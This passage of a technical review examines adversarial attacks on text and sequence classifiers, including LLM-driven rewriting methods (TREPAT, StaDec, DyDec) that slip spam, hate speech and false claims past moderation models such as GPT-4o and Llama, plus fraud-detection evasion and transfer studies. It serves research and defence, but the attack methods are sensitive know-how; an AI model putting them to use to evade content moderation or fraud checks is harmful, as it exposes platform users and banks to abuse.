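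| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random order | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% / 0.72 | 34.6% / 0.71 | 56.3% / 0.54 | 38.7% / 0.71 |
| False claims | 41 | 30.9% / 0.76 | 16.8% / 0.75 | 64.4% / 0.73 | 44.4% / 0.82 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% / 0.53 | 6.3% / 0.48 | 17.1% / 0.69 | 14.2% / 0.87 |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 11.0% / 0.67 | 30.0% / 0.90 | 18.5% / 0.94 |

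BERT-Attack failed completely on news articles because it needs one query per word to rank the words, so with a 700-word article it uses up its 50 queries before it replaces anything. The version that skips this step is a fairer comparison, and against the smaller Gemma model it changed the label of more articles (27.8%) than either version of TREPAT (22.5% and 15.0%). TREPAT still had the better combined score there, because that score multiplies success by BLEURT and by character similarity.

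By this combined score, one of the two versions of TREPAT came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and target. Its advantage was largest when the attacker could make few queries, and at 250 queries per text a search method designed for unlimited queries overtook it. An attacker who trains a substitute model may need even fewer queries. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports success on up to 50.81% of texts with one query each.

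Using a stronger LLM did not clearly improve TREPAT. Przybyła and colleagues compared six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the smallest had the best combined score on both rumours and partisan news. Choosing the style of the rewrite was at least as useful as choosing a stronger model. Making journalism and encyclopaedia text less formal, or tweets more formal, worked better than plain rephrasing, perhaps because the classifiers' training data contained few examples in those styles.

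The limit of 50 queries is realistic, but TREPAT needs the target's probability after every query, and platforms normally show users only whether a post has been accepted or removed. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement deliberately, so that platforms could test their own classifiers with the method but outsiders could not easily use it against them.

Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, also attack classifiers that return a score. They have an LLM paraphrase the text, then make further changes around the words that most affect the prediction, using synonyms, misspellings and extra neutral words. On single-sentence and full-length reviews, they report fooling the classifiers 29–85% more often than the best rival method while preserving the meaning about as well. If these are relative gains,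 their method would succeed on between 52 and 74 texts in 100 where the rival succeeded on 40.

### StaDec and DyDec

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers that are themselves LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. These models label a text from an instruction alone, without training on labelled examples. The attacker sees only the label, which is closer to what a user of a real platform would see.

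Their stronger design, DyDec, uses several LLM calls. The first gives a possible explanation for the target's label, and the second turns it into a rewriting instruction tailored to the text. The third rewrites the text, and the fourth rates how similar the result is to the original, from 1 to 10. If the label hasn't changed or the rating is too low, the attacker feeds this information back and tries again, up to eight times, which amounts to at most about ten queries to the target. StaDec leaves out the explanation and the tailored instruction. With GPT-4o, it cost 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for DyDec.

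The researchers took 100 texts from each of four datasets and 300 from a second spam dataset, and attacked those that the target model had labelled correctly. All the originals were spam, hateful, toxic or false, and the attacker tried to make them pass as harmless or true. The table gives the percentage that did. In the last column, GPT-4o was the attacker and Llama was the target. In the other columns, the same model was both attacker and target.

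| Dataset | DyDec, Llama | StaDec, Llama | DyDec, GPT-4o | StaDec, GPT-4o | DyDec, GPT-4o against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5 | 74.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 | 53.1 |
| Hateful tweets | 98.9 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| False political claims | 100 | 100 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Second spam dataset | 61.3 | 75.4 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

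PromptAttack, a 2023 method in which an LLM makes fixed kinds of edits, never exceeded 1.2% on these targets. The feedback and the freedom to rewrite therefore made a large difference. But the percentages are rough because the samples are small and the models' output varies. A separate test with apparently the same settings gave DyDec 59.5% instead of 65.5% on GPT-4o's false claims. Both targets date from 2024, and the experiments don't show how well the attacks would work on newer models.

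Sultana and colleagues then tested the successful texts on other classifiers that had not been used in the attack, most of them much smaller. The new classifiers mislabelled between 68% and 100% of the texts DyDec had made with GPT-4o, and between 82% and 100% of those made with Llama. These rates include only texts on which the original attack had succeeded. For spam messages, the attack with GPT-4o succeeded 51.5% of the time, and 86.3% of those successes transferred, so an attacker starting with 100 correctly labelled messages would get about 44 past both classifiers.

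### Whether the rewritten text deserves its old label

The 100% transfer rate for hateful tweets may be the weakest result in the study, because the rewritten tweets may no longer be hateful. DyDec's tailored instruction was to keep the meaning but remove the hateful language. In one example, the original tweet gives a woman a score out of ten and calls her "this bitch", and the rewrite rates "this person" instead. A moderator might well allow the new tweet. If it is no longer hateful, the classifiers that accept it are correct, and their agreement isn't evidence that they share a weakness.

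The toxic comments have the same problem. DyDec rewrote a furious, obscene complaint about a Wikipedia editor as a stern but polite one. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites of hateful and toxic text tend to be less aggressive. They also make the fair criticism that classifiers react too strongly to slang, but to show this they would need milder texts that people still consider hateful.

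A small change of wording can matter even more in a false claim, because it can make the claim true. DyDec changed a claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan guarantee to a claim that he supported it. He could have supported the guarantee without being responsible for it, so someone would have to check the new claim before counting the classifier's changed answer as a mistake.

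Spam is better evidence, because a message can change a lot and still serve the spammer's purpose. One rewrite turned a vague announcement with a phone number into a more convincing message about billing with the same number, which is still spam and probably more dangerous. Other examples are weaker evidence. StaDec often reduced messages to a few fragments, and many rewrites left out the link or phone number that the spammer wanted people to use. An attacker could put it back by hand, but the classifier might then recognise the message as spam again.

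Automatic similarity scores are not a reliable way to judge these cases. The billing message had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 to its original when measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into embeddings. Two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other a complete failure, had a similarity of 0.82. A filter based on this measure would reject the billing message, which kept its spam label, and accept a rewrite that reversed the original's meaning.

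Sultana and colleagues therefore used an LLM as the judge, and GPT-4o gave the success and failure pair the lowest possible rating. But Llama gave high ratings to StaDec's shortened spam. Llama also gave DyDec's rewritten hateful tweets an average rating of 7.7 out of 10, although their average cosine similarity was 0.10. At least one of these measures must be badly wrong about those tweets, but the study has no independent human ratings to show which.

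Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare 350 pairs of successful attacks. Each pair contained one attack by TREPAT and one by the best rival method on the same text, and the linguists did not know which was which. The table gives the share of clear decisions that favoured TREPAT.

| Task | Better at keeping the meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| False claims | 65.8% | 40.5% |
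| Rumours | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Partisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |

When the linguists judged the same cases, they agreed with each other on 75% of them for meaning and 63% for naturalness. On propaganda, BERT-Attack and the better version of TREPAT had about the same BLEURT score, but the linguists preferred TREPAT by almost two to one, so their judgments add information that the BLEURT scores lack.

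But the better of two rewrites can still change the meaning. For a claim about a "1986 film", BERT-Attack changed the year to 1987, which made a true claim false. TREPAT kept the year but produced the clumsy phrase "american 1986 american movie". In another case, TREPAT deleted the name of an American football team from the evidence for a claim that a player belonged to that team. The claim then had much less support, so a different answer from a fact-checking classifier would be justified. To measure how often the correct label stays the same, the linguists would have had to label the altered texts from scratch, as readers did in some earlier studies of word substitution.

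### A genetic algorithm without a large language model

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) attack text classifiers using word embeddings and a different search method, a genetic algorithm called GAversary. It keeps a group of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each candidate is a list of word replacements, such as "word 2 becomes apples".

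The search starts with candidates with up to five replacements each. It favours candidates that bring the target closer to the wrong answer and combines them in pairs. Each replacement in a pair has a 50% chance of passing to the new candidate. The search then picks another word at random, finds replacements whose embeddings suit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that most affects the target's score. Combining candidates can find pairs of edits that work only together, which greedy search may miss.

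The targets classified film-review sentences, averaging 20 words, and news articles, averaging 43. The table gives the target's accuracy after each attack, then the percentage of words changed and the average number of queries. A2T uses gradients to choose which words to replace, so it needs fewer queries but also needs a model's parameters.

| Target and text | Accuracy before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
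|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, reviews | 76.8% | 27.6% / 12.9 / 59 | 44.3% / 13.7 / 16 | 5.8% / 21.4 / 92 |
| BERT, reviews | 84.2% | 36.5% / 13.7 / 63 | 59.8% / 12.0 / 18 | 19.5% / 20.7 / 133 |
| Convolutional network, news | 91.6% | 73.9% / 6.7 / 114 | 82.2% / 8.5 / 27 | 56.9% / 13.1 / 204 |
| BERT, news | 95.1% | 81.6% / 7.3 / 123 | 82.9% / 7.7 / 27 | 73.2% / 12.3 / 218 |

GAversary did the most damage in every test but changed nearly twice as many words as the other attacks. Its query counts are also surprisingly low. Building the first group of 20 candidates takes 100 alterations, and most of these should require testing several words on the target. An average of 92 queries is therefore plausible only if the search often stops before the group is complete.

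GAversary's average similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder was between 0.83 and 0.88, slightly lower than its rivals'. Some samples were less similar in meaning than these scores suggest. For example, GAversary changed the "figures" from a real-life story to "numerals" and a "dramatic piece" of filmmaking to a "whopping piece". Singh and colleagues also found that all three attacks replaced proper names with similar ones, such as one Australian city with another.

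An attacker who only wants to change a classifier's answer on a short text therefore doesn't need an LLM. TREPAT's results support this, since its combined score on propaganda was no better than BERT-Attack's when the target was BERT. An LLM seems most useful for long texts and tight query limits, because one rephrasing supplies several changes that already fit their sentence. TREPAT fooled BERT on 18.5% to 30% of 709-word articles with at most 50 queries, while GAversary needed an average of 218 for 43-word news items. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different tasks and neither ran the other's method.

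### Detecting altered text

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for altered text by testing how much its embedding depends on individual words. GPS uses the target's gradients to find the 20 most important words and hides them one at a time. For each word, it computes

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(e, e_k)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the whole text and $e_k$ is the embedding with word $k$ hidden. A small recurrent network then reads these values, together with each word's importance, and decides whether someone has altered the text.

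The average of $s_k$ was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for genuine ones. When the researchers hid words at random, the average was still nearly twice as high for altered texts, so the instability doesn't come only from the replaced words. However, the detector was considerably more accurate when they chose the words by gradient than when they chose them at random.

The detector's accuracy exceeded 85% in only 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, target and attack, though the paper reports accuracy above 85%. Accuracy averaged 88.5% on equal numbers of altered and genuine texts, with averages of about 93% against DeepWordBug's spelling errors and 83% against BERT-Attack. When trained only on DeepWordBug, the detector had an F1 of just 0.65 against BERT-Attack.

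Tuck and Verma did not test GPS on text rewritten by an LLM. It might work, because a text that has barely crossed the boundary between two classes could be unstable however the attacker produced it. But a full rewrite spreads the changes over many words, so no single word might stand out. The trend from spelling errors to well-chosen words is another reason to doubt that GPS would work.

Sultana and colleagues tested detectors on their own rewrites, and the detectors missed most of them. One detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, with a threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of genuine texts. It missed at least 77% of the rewrites in every test, and an LLM used as a detector missed at least 92%. Paraphrasing the text before classifying it restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the rewritten spam, but for less than 8% of the hateful and toxic texts.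 These failures, too, are difficult to interpret without human labels, because a text that has really become harmless should be hard to detect.

### Purchases and diagnoses

None of these studies attacks classifiers of purchase or diagnosis-code sequences. DILMA comes closest, but it adjusts a masked language model trained on such sequences rather than prompting a general LLM. Its results therefore don't show whether a model trained mostly on text would choose better replacements.

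TREPAT's search would work on codes without much change, since it needs only a list of possible edits and a score from the target classifier. Producing the edits would be harder. An LLM may be able to interpret standard merchant codes, but it couldn't interpret a bank's own transaction codes without an explanation. More importantly, a purchase history can't be paraphrased the way a sentence can, because changing the list of purchases changes the spending it describes. An LLM would be more useful to a cardholder for suggesting ordinary-looking purchases to add.

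In medical records, two codings of the same illness are close to paraphrases. A researcher could have an LLM suggest alternative codings of a patient's visits, ask clinicians to remove any that describe a different condition, and test whether the rest change the predicted risk. This would avoid the main weakness of the text experiments, because clinicians would confirm that the right answer had not changed before the researcher counted an attack as a success.

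## Experiments on transfer between models, tasks and domains

Researchers who run one attack on headlines, purchases and diagnoses often conclude that it transfers between domains. That claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

### Four claims about domains

The weakest claim about transfer is that an attack method works in a new domain after the attacker retrains every model the method needs. DILMA's results on text, bank and medical data are of this kind. A stronger claim is that a component of the attack transfers, such as a language model that an attacker trains on one dataset and then uses unchanged against a classifier trained on another.

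An even stronger claim is that the same changed sequence also fools a classifier trained elsewhere. For a model trained on purchases and one trained on English text, this claim is undefined rather than false, because the two models share no tokens. Someone could translate a merchant code into words such as "telecommunication services", but the result would depend on the translation. Since a phone bill has no news topic, there would also be no correct label to compare the result with.

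Transfer between two banks can be tested because merchant category codes are largely standard, but the payment amounts in the tokens are harder to match. In the 2021 bank study, Fursov and colleagues sorted amounts into bins with equal numbers of payments, so the same amount might fall in bin 40 at one bank and bin 60 at another with poorer customers. Two hospitals that both use ICD-10 could exchange altered records more easily, although their coding habits may differ.

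Classifiers in different domains might share a weakness even if neither can take the other's sequences as input. For example, a bank model and a hospital model could both give too much weight to the last few events. Fursov and colleagues suspected that recurrent networks do this with purchases, and Sun and colleagues found that their attack on intensive-care records mostly changed recent readings.

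The usual classifications of transfer are narrower. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models, between machine-learning techniques and between tasks. Wang and colleagues, whose text attack can succeed with one query, count it as transfer between tasks when an example made for a classifier also misleads a summariser. In all these cases, a second model receives the same altered input, so retraining an attack method wouldn't count as transfer.

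In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, an early and influential paper, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) claimed that adversarial examples made for one model often affect another with a different architecture or training set, provided that both perform the same task. Most later experiments vary one of these factors at a time.

### Counting only the failures that the attack caused

A transfer rate can overstate an attack's effect because the second model makes mistakes even without an attack. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 sequences to fool model A, then gives them to model B, which misclassifies 300. The transfer rate appears to be 30%. But if those 300 include all 120 sequences that B misclassified before they were altered, the attack caused only 180 of the errors. B had classified the other 880 originals correctly, so the corrected rate is 180/880, or about 20%.

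In general, the corrected rate is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{B(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } B(x'_i) \neq y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{B(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

where $B$ is the second model's prediction, $x_i$ an original sequence, $x'_i$ the altered one and $y_i$ the right answer. The totals before and after the attack are not enough to calculate it. If the attack had accidentally corrected 40 of the 120 earlier mistakes, the same 300 failures would include 220 new ones, and the rate would be 25%.

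Transfer rates also depend on which sequences are tested. Many studies test model B only on sequences that have already fooled model A. If the attack fools A 60% of the time and 20% of those successes transfer, an attacker who has to choose a sequence in advance succeeds against B about 12% of the time.

A further correction would subtract the failures that random edits also cause. If the same number of random changes made B fail on 5% of the sequences it had classified correctly, only 15 of the 20 percentage points would come from choosing the changes to fool A. Few of the studies below make all these corrections.

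### Different models of the same text

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the first systematic study of which design choices affect transfer between text classifiers, covering network architecture, tokenisation, word embeddings and capacity (roughly, the size of the network).

Tokenisation could affect transfer because it determines how much an edit changes a model's input. If an attacker replaces a common adjective with a rare synonym, a model with a fixed vocabulary may treat the synonym as unknown and lose its meaning. A model that splits rare words into familiar pieces keeps part of that meaning, so the same edit can affect it less.

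CASCADA's bank models combined merchant code, transaction type and amount in one token, while the contest's credit model had a separate embedding for each feature. If an attacker changes only the amount, CASCADA's models receive an entirely different token, but the credit model still receives the same merchant code. An attack might therefore transfer poorly between two banks that use the same merchant codes and the same kind of network but different tokens, though researchers have not tested this.

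Yuan and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to choose a group of models to attack together. Examples that fooled this group also fooled almost all the other models. Groups of substitutes did less well in the credit-default tournament, but the attackers there tried only a few combinations.

From their adversarial examples, Yuan and colleagues then derived word-replacement rules, which say that replacing one particular word with another tends to fool many models. A later version of the procedure works as follows:

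1. The researcher collects altered texts that fooled the models they were made for.
2. For each replacement in a text, he records how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell.
3. He averages these falls over all the texts that contain the same replacement.
4. To attack a new text, he applies the rules with the largest averages first.

If a text contains two replacements and the model's confidence falls by 0.6, each rule gets credit for the full 0.6. A harmless replacement that often accompanies a harmful one will therefore look harmful too. Yuan and colleagues propose the rules mainly for diagnosing faults in a model, and someone doing that can easily test each replacement alone.

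Altered texts written by a language model can also transfer between architectures. *Exploring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, reports moderate transfer for them. Sultana and colleagues report much higher rates for StaDec and DyDec, but some of their rewritten texts may no longer have matched the original label.

### An LSTM attacked through a convolutional network

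The 2021 bank study contains the closest equivalent for purchases to the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of the target model's predictions that each black-box attack changed. The first figure is for a GRU attacked through another GRU, and the second is for an LSTM attacked through a convolutional network.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Credit scoring |
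|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamplingFool | 55 / 55 | 71 / 22 | 31 / 54 | 22 / 16 |
| FGSM | 51 / 52 | 79 / 22 | 53 / 70 | 33 / 24 |
| LM FGSM | 50 / 55 | 80 / 62 | 56 / 45 | 33 / not given |
| Concat SamplingFool | 51 / 60 | 75 / 18 | 38 / 50 | 27 / 35 |
| Concat FGSM | 53 / 70 | 81 / 20 | 54 / 57 | 56 / 36 |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that the attacks are much less effective when the models are of different kinds. This fits the Age 2 results, but across all 19 comparisons, the attack on the LSTM changed more answers in nine, fewer in nine and the same number in one. Some of these attacks made different numbers of edits in the two tests. The two Concat attacks always added the same number of purchases, and they did better against the LSTM in five of eight comparisons.

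The target changed along with the substitute, so the test can't isolate the effect of a mismatch between the two. The LSTM may have been easier to fool than the GRU on Age 1 and harder on Age 2. Separating the two effects would require attacking the same LSTM twice, once through another LSTM and once through a convolutional network.

The Age 2 results are strange in other ways. Four of the five attacks made the LSTM more confident in its original answer on average. The printed rise for Concat SamplingFool is 0.81, but with four age groups the model's chosen answer must start with a confidence of at least 0.25, so it can't rise by more than 0.75. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.08. LM FGSM, which is FGSM with an extra restriction, changed almost three times as many answers as FGSM while making fewer than half as many edits. This row may come from a different pair of models.

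These percentages include wrong answers that became right, so they are not corrected transfer rates either. The LSTM classified 55% of the clients correctly in Age 1 and 67% in Age 2. Given these accuracies and the share of answers that changed, the corrected rate of Concat FGSM was at least 46% on Age 1 and at most 30% on Age 2, so it was higher on Age 1 even on the least favourable assumptions.

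In the same study, appending four purchases also changed 98% of a convolutional network's predictions on Age 1. Fursov and colleagues say such a network is not sensitive to the position of events, so this result casts doubt on the idea that appended purchases work because recurrent networks give more weight to recent events.

### Card fraud and loan decisions

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues report a much higher transfer rate for single card payments. They used FGSM to attack a logistic regression trained on payments made by European cardholders in 2013, which reduced the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. They then tested a random forest on the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression had missed, and it missed 34 of them (94%).

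Excluding frauds that the forest had already missed before the attack would barely change the success rate. The paper's table of predictions shows no such misses, although the forest's stated recall of 0.95 would mean about five. Even if all five were among the 36 attempts, the corrected rate would be 29/31, which is still 94%. The small sample matters more, because with 34 successes in 36 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 99%.

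The attack also made very large changes, shifting every feature by 2.2, including 28 anonymised ones that are mixtures of the original fields. In the paper's example, one of these went from −0.002 to −2.2. Nobody can tell whether any real payment would produce the new values. The amount changed by only 2.2, from 19.73 to 17.53, so the attack presumably relied on the anonymised features. The paper does not compare the attack with random shifts of the same size, which might also have made the forest misclassify payments.

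The logistic regression caught 56% of the frauds however large the shift became beyond 2.2, which suggests a technical problem. An FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ lowers this model's log-odds of fraud by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a large enough step should hide every fraud. Rounding may be the cause. If the software rounds a very confident prediction to exactly 1, it calculates a gradient of zero and the attack changes nothing. The 36 successful attacks would then all be on frauds about which the model was less certain.

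*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) finds changes to loan applications that alter a neural network's decision, and tests them on a random forest trained on the same data. It counts only applicants on whom the two models originally agreed, which is a better way to measure transfer. Over 100 repetitions, 86.1% of the changes also altered the forest's decision.

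But these changes are meant to explain to an applicant what would have led to a different answer. If the explanation is that he asked for too large a loan, both models should change their decision when he asks for less. A high transfer rate then suggests that the explanation is sensible, and doesn't imply that the models share a flaw.

In the credit-default tournament, by contrast, changes made to fool a neural network had almost no effect on boosted trees, which use summary features instead of the sequence. The models in the fraud and loan studies used the same columns, but that doesn't guarantee transfer. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) attributes the low success of earlier black-box attacks in its field to weak transfer between neural networks and tree models.

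### A generator trained on several tasks

All the attacks compared so far involve two models of the same task. In *CT-GAT*, Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to reuse a component across tasks. They trained BART, a transformer that reads one text and writes another, to turn ordinary texts into adversarial ones. Its training examples were texts altered by other, successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. These texts came from six datasets covering two tasks, detecting abusive language and judging sentiment.

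To attack a new classifier, the generator keeps producing versions of a text until one changes the predicted label. It uses the target's outputs only to decide when to stop, not to learn. The targets were BERT classifiers trained on ten other datasets. The table gives success rates in percent. "Words only" is a version of the generator trained only on word replacements, not on misspellings and similar changes to letters.

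| Task | Dataset | Best rival attack | CT-GAT, words only | CT-GAT | Average queries, CT-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | 7.2 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 93 |
| Misinformation | SATNews | 30.6 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 70 |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | 43.0 | 19.5 | 56.2 | 55 |
| Disinformation | CGFake | 97.2 | 69.3 | 99.2 | 6 |
| Toxic content | Founta | 97.0 | 90.3 | 99.3 | 39 |
| Toxic content | Jigsaw2018 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 35 |
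| Spam | SpamAssassin | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 59 |
| Spam | Enron | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 39 |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 90.3 | 53.0 | 88.0 | 19 |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 92.4 | 42.0 | 86.8 | 27 |

CT-GAT had the highest success rate on seven of the ten datasets. Two of the ten cover toxic content, which is close to one of its training tasks, so the other eight are a better test of transfer between tasks. On those eight, its success rate averaged about 50% and ranged from 4.2% to 99.2%.

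Text length explains this range better than similarity between tasks does. DeepWordBug, one of the other attacks tested, needs more queries for longer texts, so its query counts give a rough indication of length. It used 182 to 431 queries per text on the four datasets where CT-GAT did worst, and 22 to 162 on the other six. The other attacks also did badly on those four. On CGFake, where CT-GAT nearly always succeeded, BERT-Attack succeeded 94.6% of the time without any training on other tasks, so that classifier seems to have been easy to fool with almost any method.

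Changes to letters account for much of the transfer. When the generator learned only from word replacements, its average success fell from 50% to 24% on the eight less familiar datasets, but only from 87% to 79% on the two toxic-content datasets. In one example from the paper, "true" becomes "tru e", which breaks up a word that BERT would otherwise recognise. This works whatever the task, because all the targets split text in the same way. Purchase data has no equivalent, because merchant codes can't be misspelled.

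A defence experiment supports this reading. Lv and colleagues trained a generator to do the reverse and restore altered texts before they reached the classifier. On CGFake, it reduced DeepWordBug's success rate from 41.7% to 1.25%, but BERT-Attack's only from 94.6% to 92.75%. DeepWordBug's changes to letters evidently follow a regular pattern that a model can learn and undo, while BERT-Attack's word replacements are much less predictable.

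Lv and colleagues argue that combining tasks improves the attack. They tested this by training first on one hate-speech dataset, then on three datasets of abusive language, and finally on six datasets that included sentiment and other data. The success rate of the word-based generator rose from 62% to 74% on Jigsaw2018 and from 94% to 96% on Founta, but fell from 86% to 52% on a third test set, made up of tweets. Word-replacement rules extracted from the same data improved on all three test sets. On the tweets, the rules from all six datasets reached 55%, slightly better than the generator's 52%.

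They also checked whether different models depend on the same words. For each model, they hid one word at a time and selected the 20% of words that most affected its confidence. They then compared two models' selections by their Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. If two models each select 20 words and share ten, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Random selections had a similarity of 0.125.

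The word selections of models trained on two hate-speech datasets, Founta and Hatebase, had a similarity of 0.32. The similarity was 0.52 between the model trained on tweets and the one trained on Hatebase, so a shared task doesn't explain the overlap. BERT's selection had a similarity of 0.51 with both RoBERTa's and XLNet's, while RoBERTa's and XLNet's had a similarity of exactly 1. An error in the comparison seems more likely than two separately trained networks depending on exactly the same words.

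Some of the successful examples were not adversarial, because the alteration had changed the correct label. Lv and colleagues asked five people to judge 40 altered texts from each of two datasets. The altered text no longer deserved its original label in 16.5% of the judgements on Founta and 3.5% of those on FAS. These figures are lower than for some of the free rewrites by large language models, perhaps because changing letters inside a word rarely changes what a text is about.

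### Shared tasks and shared datasets

The generator produces new texts for every target. A more direct test is to alter a text until it fools one classifier, then give the same text to a classifier trained for something else. Guzmán and Yaacoub did this with published language models in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Examples in NLP*, a student poster that was not peer-reviewed. The table gives the relative fall in the second model's accuracy, in percent. The number after the slash is the result when the two models swapped roles.

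| What the two models share | BAE | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar domain and same task | 29.6 / 14.4 | 30.8 / 13.8 | 24.0 / 7.1 |
| Same task only | 17.4 / 11.6 | 12.3 / 10.6 | 9.7 / 7.3 |
| Similar domain only | 7.5 / 6.1 | 4.8 / 2.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 |
| Neither | 6.9 / 4.5 | 8.6 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 5.9 |

A shared task mattered much more for transfer than a shared domain. Altered texts transferred better from a tweet sentiment classifier to a film review sentiment classifier than from a tweet irony detector to a tweet sentiment classifier. On average, attacks transferred no better between models with similar domains but different tasks than between models with neither in common.

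This evidence is useful but limited. Each row comes from a single pair of models, and the models differ in more than domain and task. All are versions of RoBERTa, so they share an architecture and a tokeniser. The poster has no results for random edits, which matters most for the smallest figures. If misspelling a few random words also lowered accuracy by 5%, transfer would account for at most 3.6 points of any figure in the bottom two rows.

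Fixed phrases that fool one sentiment classifier can also partly transfer to another with a different architecture or training dataset. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes short phrases that mislead a classifier when added to many different texts. Phrases found with an LSTM reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. They also reduced the accuracy of a second LSTM, trained on a different collection of film reviews, by 18% to 34%.

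Transfer between tasks matters more in practice with a newer kind of classifier, in which one model answers many different questions about a text. In *FlipJev* (2026), endings found for one dataset and question changed an average of 18% of the same model's answers when used with another. This differs from transfer between separately trained models because all the tasks share the same parameters.

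The clearest comparison between datasets of records, rather than text, comes from network security. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of two network traffic datasets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They altered records with BoundaryAttack, which needs only the target model's predicted labels. It starts from a record that the target already misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original record while keeping the label wrong. They then tested the altered records on all four models.

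The attacks transferred at rates of 89% to 100% between models trained on the same collection, but at 5% to 44% between models trained on different collections, even though Patil and colleagues had restricted the data to ten features with the same meaning in both. They attribute the drop to differences between the datasets, whose records fall in largely separate regions when plotted by their main patterns of variation.

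The low rates may reflect a model that works poorly on another network's data rather than one that resists attacks. A model trained on one network might label nearly all traffic from another as an attack. Few altered attacks would then get past it, but it would be useless on that network. If the model had instead missed many of the other network's attacks before they were altered, some of the 5% to 44% would be those earlier mistakes, and the corrected rate would be lower. Both problems can arise whenever a classifier receives data from a new population, such as a different bank's customers.

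The high rates within a dataset are limited evidence of transfer between different kinds of model, because both kinds tested were ensembles of decision trees. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a measure of how feasible a transfer attack on an intrusion detector is. Such attacks assume that the attacker's model and the target use matching features and overlapping data, but both assumptions may be false for a real system.

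### Why an altered input fools two models

The simplest explanation for why attacks transfer between models is that the models have similar training data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regressions trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. They are trained on different examples but end up with similar weights. If the weights for two features are (2, −1) in one model and (1.8, −1.1) in the other, lowering the first feature by 1 and raising the second by 1 reduces the first model's score by 3 and the second's by 2.9.

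Attacks on larger networks may transfer poorly even when the attacker's training data comes from the same source as the target's. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that networks were much less susceptible when the attacker's model had the same architecture but was trained on a different subset of the data. A bank that keeps its customer records private may therefore gain some protection, even if an attacker can obtain other records from the same bank.

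A related explanation is that a dataset contains features that help prediction but are easy to change. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) credits this idea to Ilyas and colleagues (2019). For example, if young customers of a bank buy more phone top-ups than older ones, all good classifiers of age will use this difference, whatever their architecture, and an older customer can mislead them all by buying a few top-ups. The same trick shouldn't work at another bank where customers of all ages top up equally often.

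This explanation fits the network-traffic results, where attacks transferred between models but much less between datasets, better than it fits the tournament results. In the tournament, the boosted trees had learned to reproduce the averaged network's predictions, so the two models agreed closely on ordinary clients. Yet changes that badly misled a single network of the same design barely affected the trees. Models trained on the same data can make similar predictions while relying on different patterns, and an attack may exploit patterns that only one of them uses.

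Architecture and input format therefore also matter. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) concludes that transfer depends mainly on how similar the two models or datasets are. Pre-training makes models more similar, and in the study of medical images, attacks on two of the datasets (ophthalmology and radiology) transferred better between pre-trained networks than between networks trained from scratch. If the same holds for patient histories, hospitals that adapt the same published transformer will share more weaknesses than hospitals that train their own.

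Defences can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar parts of an input, even across architectures, while ordinary classifiers show little such overlap. As a result, attacks transfer better between adversarially trained models. Adversarial training could therefore make a bank's model harder to fool, but also make a competitor's adversarially trained model a better substitute for crafting attacks against it.

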